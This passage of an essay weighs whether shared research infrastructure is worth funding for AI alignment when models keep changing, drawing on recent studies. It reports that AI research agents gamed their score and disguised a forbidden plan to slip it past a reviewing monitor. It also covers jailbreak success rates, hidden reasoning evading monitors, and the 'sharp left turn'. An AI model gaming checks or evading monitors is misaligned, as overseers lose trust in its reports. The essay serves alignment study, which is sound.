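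If shared infrastructure succeeded because its targets stayed the same, projects with moving targets should mostly have failed. But WHO has run its influenza network since 1952, Route Views has recorded routing tables since the 1990s, TREC has gone through dozens of tracks, and OSS-Fuzz finds flaws in recently rewritten code.

A defender of the objection can reply that well-known examples overstate the average return, because failed infrastructures leave few papers and no anniversary articles. Suppose that every surviving project returned $3.35 per dollar, as TREC did on the lower estimate, and every forgotten one returned nothing. Funders would then break even only if at least 30 percent of their money had gone to survivors, or 20 percent on the higher estimate. Nobody seems to know the true share.

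The moving fields do include some failures. PlanetLab closed, the KDD Cup data misled researchers for years, and NIST gave up describing every vulnerability. But these projects were famous before they failed, so they don't make up for the obscure failures that are missing. The same bias affects the stationary cases. The Human Genome Project is widely cited because it succeeded, and a fair comparison would also need the forgotten projects with stationary targets.

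Shared infrastructure that survives hasn't necessarily been worth its cost, either. Researchers kept using KDD Cup 99 long after its faults were public, because other papers had used it and little else was available. An agency may renew a programme for similar reasons. The defender is right that there is little proof outside TREC that infrastructure for moving targets is worth its cost. That doesn't mean it isn't, and the evidence for stationary targets is hardly better.

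A more specific doubt is that the Internet kept its core protocols while almost everything else about it changed, and nothing guarantees that AI will have a similar constant. Route Views could collect routes for decades because networks never stopped using the Border Gateway Protocol to announce them. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of ways to use interpretability for safety, covers only language models that use the Transformer, the dominant network design, and write one token after another. According to its limitations section, the techniques may not work on other designs. A change of design could therefore make a whole class of tools useless at once, which never happened to Route Views.

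TREC is the better comparison because search engines did change their method, from counting words to neural networks and then to systems that write answers. TREC's scoring kept working after the first change because it depends only on which documents a system returns, but it works less well for the newer systems. Interpretability tools have also carried over to a different kind of model once, when researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a diffusion language model, though one small model is weak evidence. A change of method is still more likely to break tools that examine a network's internals than tests of its behaviour.

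### How much AI systems change

Developers often replace their models, but it is less clear whether the properties that matter for alignment change with them. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) offers direct evidence. The researchers tested eight releases from four model families in two phases and tracked the attack success rate, which is how often attempts to draw out a harmful answer succeed.

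The rate rose by 8 percent for the GPT models and by 10 percent for the Claude models. It fell by 7 percent for Pixtral and by 5 percent for Qwen. The GPT figure combines an 18 percent rise for attacks that mixed text with other media and a 4 percent fall for text-only attacks. So developers could not tell from one release's safety result whether the rate would rise or fall in the next, and those who relied on last year's test would have been too confident about some models and too worried about others.

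Some results in the same data were steadier. Pixtral's models gave the most harmful answers in both phases and Claude's the least, even though Claude's attack success rate had gone up. Flattery and cheating on tests have also turned up in model after model. A customer could have used the old ranking to choose between suppliers, but a developer could not have used it to decide whether a new model was safe to release, because a ranking doesn't show how much harm the best model still does. These flaws can also do more damage as models become more capable, for example when a model that flatters its users also manages their money.

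*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that alignment is a moving target but is not pessimistic about it. It compares alignment to parenting, marriage and economic policy, which people maintain without ever completing. On this view, both AI systems and the people they serve will keep changing, so success means continual correction, and alignment research remains necessary. A commenter objected that a system able to manage all this reliably would count as a solution, but even then people would have to keep measuring.

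### What a new generation leaves behind

The objection then becomes that shared infrastructure loses its value as models change, and some of the AI cases support it. Each time DeepMind released sparse autoencoders, the model they described was superseded within months. FrontierMath's hardest tier distinguished between the best models for fourteen months.

Methods for improving a model can also fail to carry over. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's best possible performance each method closed. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of it in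 seven days, using small open models. The copies of Claude closed 97 percent after five more days, for about $18,000.

When Anthropic applied the best of these methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Its staff attributed this to the simplicity of the trial, in which they tested one idea with a crude score. They also observed that automated researchers tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they work on. Results that depend on such opportunities are of little use on other models, whether newer or just different.

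But losing results matters only if they are hard to replace. With the evaluation framework Inspect, researchers can run an existing test on a new model by changing the model's name in a command, and they can train a new probe with a few thousand labelled examples. In both cases the old result expires, but researchers can get a new one the same way. The dispute is over what happens to work that has always needed skilled people, such as finding a training method that removes a fault from a particular model.

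### Automated researchers and the cost of re-targeting

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried giving that work to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The August study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten faults, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and posted the score for the others to read.

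The score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes on each safety benchmark. If training lifts a model from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. The agents worked to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63 but have a geometric mean of 0.43. The agents never saw the test examples and could not train on a stronger model's answers. A method scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

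On all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the faults in nearly all of Petri's simulated conversations. According to Anthropic, the methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the automated score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest.

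The prices matter more for the objection. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human participants earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost $960 per fault, or $9,600 for all ten, and repeating this for six new models a year would cost less than $60,000. The true cost is higher because these figures leave out the processors, the literature survey, the monitoring and the staff who built the system. But even several times as much would be small beside the yearly budget of the Protein Data Bank or the National Vulnerability Database. The April experiment's $22 an hour included the cost of training models, so the difference between $22 and $4 doesn't show that the price fell.

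Chen and colleagues also used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Petri supplied both the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and the final comparison, so the 65 percent may overstate the improvement. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

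Finding a method for a new model therefore seems to be getting easier where a test for the fault already exists. Chen and colleagues state that the benchmarks need curating for each model, since tasks get easier as models improve. The work has moved from inventing fixes to writing and checking tests, and the test items in the evaluation suites described earlier went out of date soonest. Some faults have no test because they are new or were too slight in weaker models for anyone to write one. Others may show up only in tasks that run for days, where an agent can't try 150 ideas in a weekend. The study's title changed accordingly, from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's research blog to a later version that restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

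A monitor also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts for cheating. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these became a reported method. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

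In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that success on measurable faults will extend to the judgments that matter most. Their argument applies even if the AI systems doing the research have no wish to deceive. Researchers can't directly observe whether a powerful model would misbehave if given the chance, so they have to infer it from substitutes such as honesty tests. They then have to combine many such results into one estimate of risk, and there is no clear standard for doing this well. AI systems trained to win human approval will make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but here they might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous model.

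They also expect automated research to be more uniform than human research, since every copy of a model shares the same weights and training. Three independent tests that each miss a fault one time in ten will all miss it one time in a thousand. If all three depend on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it as often as one time in ten. Chen and colleagues' agents did converge, and for flattery, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique. Paxson and Floyd worried about the same thing when most Internet researchers used one simulator. So re-targeting through a single shared tool may save money but lead everyone to make the same mistake.

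### What the precedents can support

People who raise this objection therefore conclude that the precedents give no reason to fund infrastructure for alignment. They can grant that sequencers and file formats would work on a moving target and still point out that alignment has no durable record comparable to the reference genome for such tools to draw on.

The objection is a fair reason to distrust the Human Genome Project as a model, but it doesn't apply to precedents from fields where the thing studied also keeps changing. Influenza laboratories have no permanent reference virus, and they manage by running one test in the same way for decades. Someone who wants to fund a standing programme of alignment tests can cite WHO's influenza network instead of the Human Genome Project.

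The reply is that alignment also differs from influenza, search and software security. Researchers have published arguments for and against three differences: results may come too late, lessons from today's models may not apply to much more capable ones, and developers control what they build.

### Whether results will come in time

Influenza will still be there to study in ten years, so better laboratory methods will still be useful then, but the most important use of an alignment result may come sooner. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, bet that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both dates are right, interpretability will become reliable only after such AI exists. He concluded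 that everyone should work faster, and that each advance helps because even a partial ability to look inside models improves the odds. He also wanted governments to use export controls on chips to gain a year or two.

The philosopher Toby Ord replies to this kind of urgency in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), arguing that experts disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that everyone should consider a wide range of dates. He thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it will happen between 3 and 100 years from now, with a median of 2038, and about a one in five chance that it will happen within five years. On those numbers, a five-year project would finish in time about four times out of five, and a ten-year project slightly more than half the time. He lists foundational research and the founding of new fields among the work that takes years to produce results but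 can then be very valuable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also argues that slow strategies are most valuable if powerful AI is further off.

Ord's view favours only some kinds of infrastructure. If AI takes longer to arrive, it will differ more from today's, and he notes that nine years earlier there were no large language models or Transformers. He therefore advises less enthusiasm for approaches that depend on the details of current AI. A detailed map of one current model depends on them about as much as any project could. He also told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages, because society would then be least prepared, but he rejected blanket advice to do only that work.

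A possible deadline most reduces the value of durable results, such as the records that made the genome a good investment. If results are worthless after the deadline, a one-in-five chance of reaching it within five years adds about 4.5 percentage points a year to the 5 percent discount rate in the earlier payoff formula. A result about a stationary target then falls from 20 years' worth of benefit to 10.6, while one with a half-life of a year falls only from 1.35 to 1.27, because it would have expired soon anyway.

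### Whether lessons from weaker models will hold

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that at some point an AI's abilities will become general very quickly and its alignment will not keep up. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and thinks it would probably break many of the system's earlier alignment properties. If he is right, a long series of measurements on weaker models could end in a jump that no one had predicted from them, as happened with influenza surveillance and subclade K.

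People who work on current models concede part of the objection. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects much to break down once models are clearly superhuman. Leike still defends learning from each version in turn, since safeguards can develop along with the models. His colleague Evan Hubinger values "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned, for testing remedies. Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further and considers present methods sufficient, partly because developers can fail many times and learn from it. He left his job in AI safety for that reason.

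In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth claims that most researchers in the field choose problems they can make progress on rather than problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

He explains it partly by selection. Newcomers who take up hard problems see correctly that they are getting nowhere and leave, for policy work for example, while those who take up easy problems produce results and keep their funding. Over time the field fills with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. He adds that individual researchers also avoid hard problems. A researcher who wonders how to tell what an AI knows when it could tamper with every sensor sees no way to begin, and returns to something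 more manageable. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD and letting them form their own community.

Wentworth's argument is about people, but it also applies to infrastructure. A shared tool makes some questions much easier to study than others, which draws researchers toward them. Researchers kept studying Gemma 2, for example, partly because good sparse autoencoders existed for it. A national programme could have the same effect on a larger scale.

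Wentworth's evidence is weaker than his explanation. He assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He also allows that the easy problems could be the right ones, since the selection process he describes would produce the same field either way. A later reviewer of the post wrote that much of what he criticises is sensible prioritisation of tractable work, and that he gets checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of people in a well-known training programme. Another reviewer found his account of flinching insightful but thought good research could also come from following curiosity, without aiming directly at the final problem.

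The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made the opposite case in November 2016. He asked people to take seriously the possibility of "prosaic" AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence built with more or less existing methods, and gave it a chance of more than 10 percent. He argued that if it happened, researchers would learn little during its construction that made alignment easier, so they would gain little by waiting. Alignment proposals at the time hardly depended on details that were still unknown, such as the exact design of the network.

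Christiano also argued for a limit on how much alignment research is slowed by not knowing the design of future AI. Suppose that each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and that the most likely design has a probability of one in four. Work on that design then has at least a quarter of the expected value it would have if everyone knew the design in advance, so knowing would speed up progress by at most a factor of four. In general the limit is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design. The limit applies only on average, so work on the wrong design may achieve almost nothing, and it does not guarantee that the research will succeed. Christiano added that if aligning such systems proved impossible, people would need to know early, because they would then have to rely on agreements not to build them.

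His premise has held up fairly well, since developers have kept scaling up neural networks. But he did not foresee how much models would learn from human writing. He expected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to produce the first such AI, and worried that no reward could convey what people want. Transformer reports that as late as 2019 leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values, and that training on huge amounts of text has since supplied much of that understanding. This change of method made an old problem smaller, but the next change could make it larger.

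Wentworth and Christiano disagree more about which problems are hard than about whether models change. If the decisive problems appear only in systems that can outwit their overseers, even well-maintained tests on present models may miss them. But if present models already have these problems in milder form, repeated measurement is the obvious way to study them. Experiments on present models can't completely settle which is the case.

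### Whether developers could build models that are easier to study

AI developers decide how their models work, at least in outline, so they could choose designs that are easier to study, whereas nobody can redesign the influenza virus to make its next change easier to see. Amodei observes that training does nothing to make a model's workings understandable to people, which is part of why concepts end up mixed together in its activations. Chen and colleagues propose training automated researchers to be easier to monitor, so that their written reasoning reveals what they are doing. Ord, in the interview with Wiblin, favoured an immediate ban on reasoning that people can't monitor.

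Developers could also give outside researchers more access to their models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, so outsiders can use them only on open models. Safety worries are greatest for the most powerful models, and companies keep most of those private, whereas influenza laboratories can at least get samples of the virus they study.

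This freedom could greatly reduce upkeep. If a company kept the same internal layout for several generations, researchers could reuse code, and perhaps results. But companies have reasons to change the layout, since an easily studied design may perform worse, and Amodei thinks any slowdown becomes politically impossible in a close race. He opposed requiring companies to test their models with interpretability methods, because he thought the methods were not yet mature enough for a law to specify. He preferred requiring companies to disclose what they do.

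Training for legibility also carries a risk. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a system that learns to satisfy human judges will make errors that those judges overlook. Similarly, a model trained to score well on a test of how readable its reasoning is may learn to write reassuring explanations. That would be the worst kind of reaction, because the target would become harder to measure while the measurements improved. Inherently simpler designs would avoid this problem, if developers can find any that perform well enough.

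### Three positions

Someone can accept that influenza surveillance and TREC were worth their cost and still think the analogy to alignment fails. They would have to believe that the expensive part of alignment research is the part that must be redone for each model, that very capable AI will arrive before the infrastructure matures, or that it will behave differently from everything measured before. The evidence is strongest against a long project to describe one model in full. Fist's proposed genome project for interpretability would be open to this criticism if its main product were a map of the models of 2025. The evidence is weaker against a five-year programme of tests, which can include each new model as it appears.

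If the analogy with the human genome holds, AI models resemble one another closely enough that a careful description of a few can serve for many, as one reference genome serves for billions of people. The best evidence for this is the shared sparse autoencoder that also worked on a fifth, separately trained model, along with curve detectors and induction heads. All of this evidence comes from small or old models, and it is still hard to show that the features found in them are real. If the similarities extended to the largest models and to new designs, a map of features could become a common reference, as GRCh38 did. Nobody outside the AI companies can currently check whether the similarities extend that far.

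**The analogy holds for tools, standards and monitoring services but not for fixed records.** This conclusion best fits the eight cases and the two kinds of alignment infrastructure. Vulnerability identifiers, TREC's scoring method, the ferret test and OSS-Fuzz have all outlasted many versions of their targets, while attack datasets, vaccine strains, test questions and sparse autoencoders have not. Some records do gain value with age, though. Old routing tables, dated collections of apps and the preserved weights of retired models all let later researchers measure change. Tools also age, as Measurement Lab found with its outdated version of Linux, and many need fresh records to work. An automated researcher is no use without current benchmarks, and an automatic judge at TREC has to be checked against human judgments.

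Funders who take this third position would pay for frameworks, shared scoring methods and repeated tests, and would expect to replace any map of a single model within a year or two. They would have to revise this position if a complete set of features for a new model ever cost about as much as running a test suite, because researchers could then make one for every generation, and it would matter much less that each went out of date.
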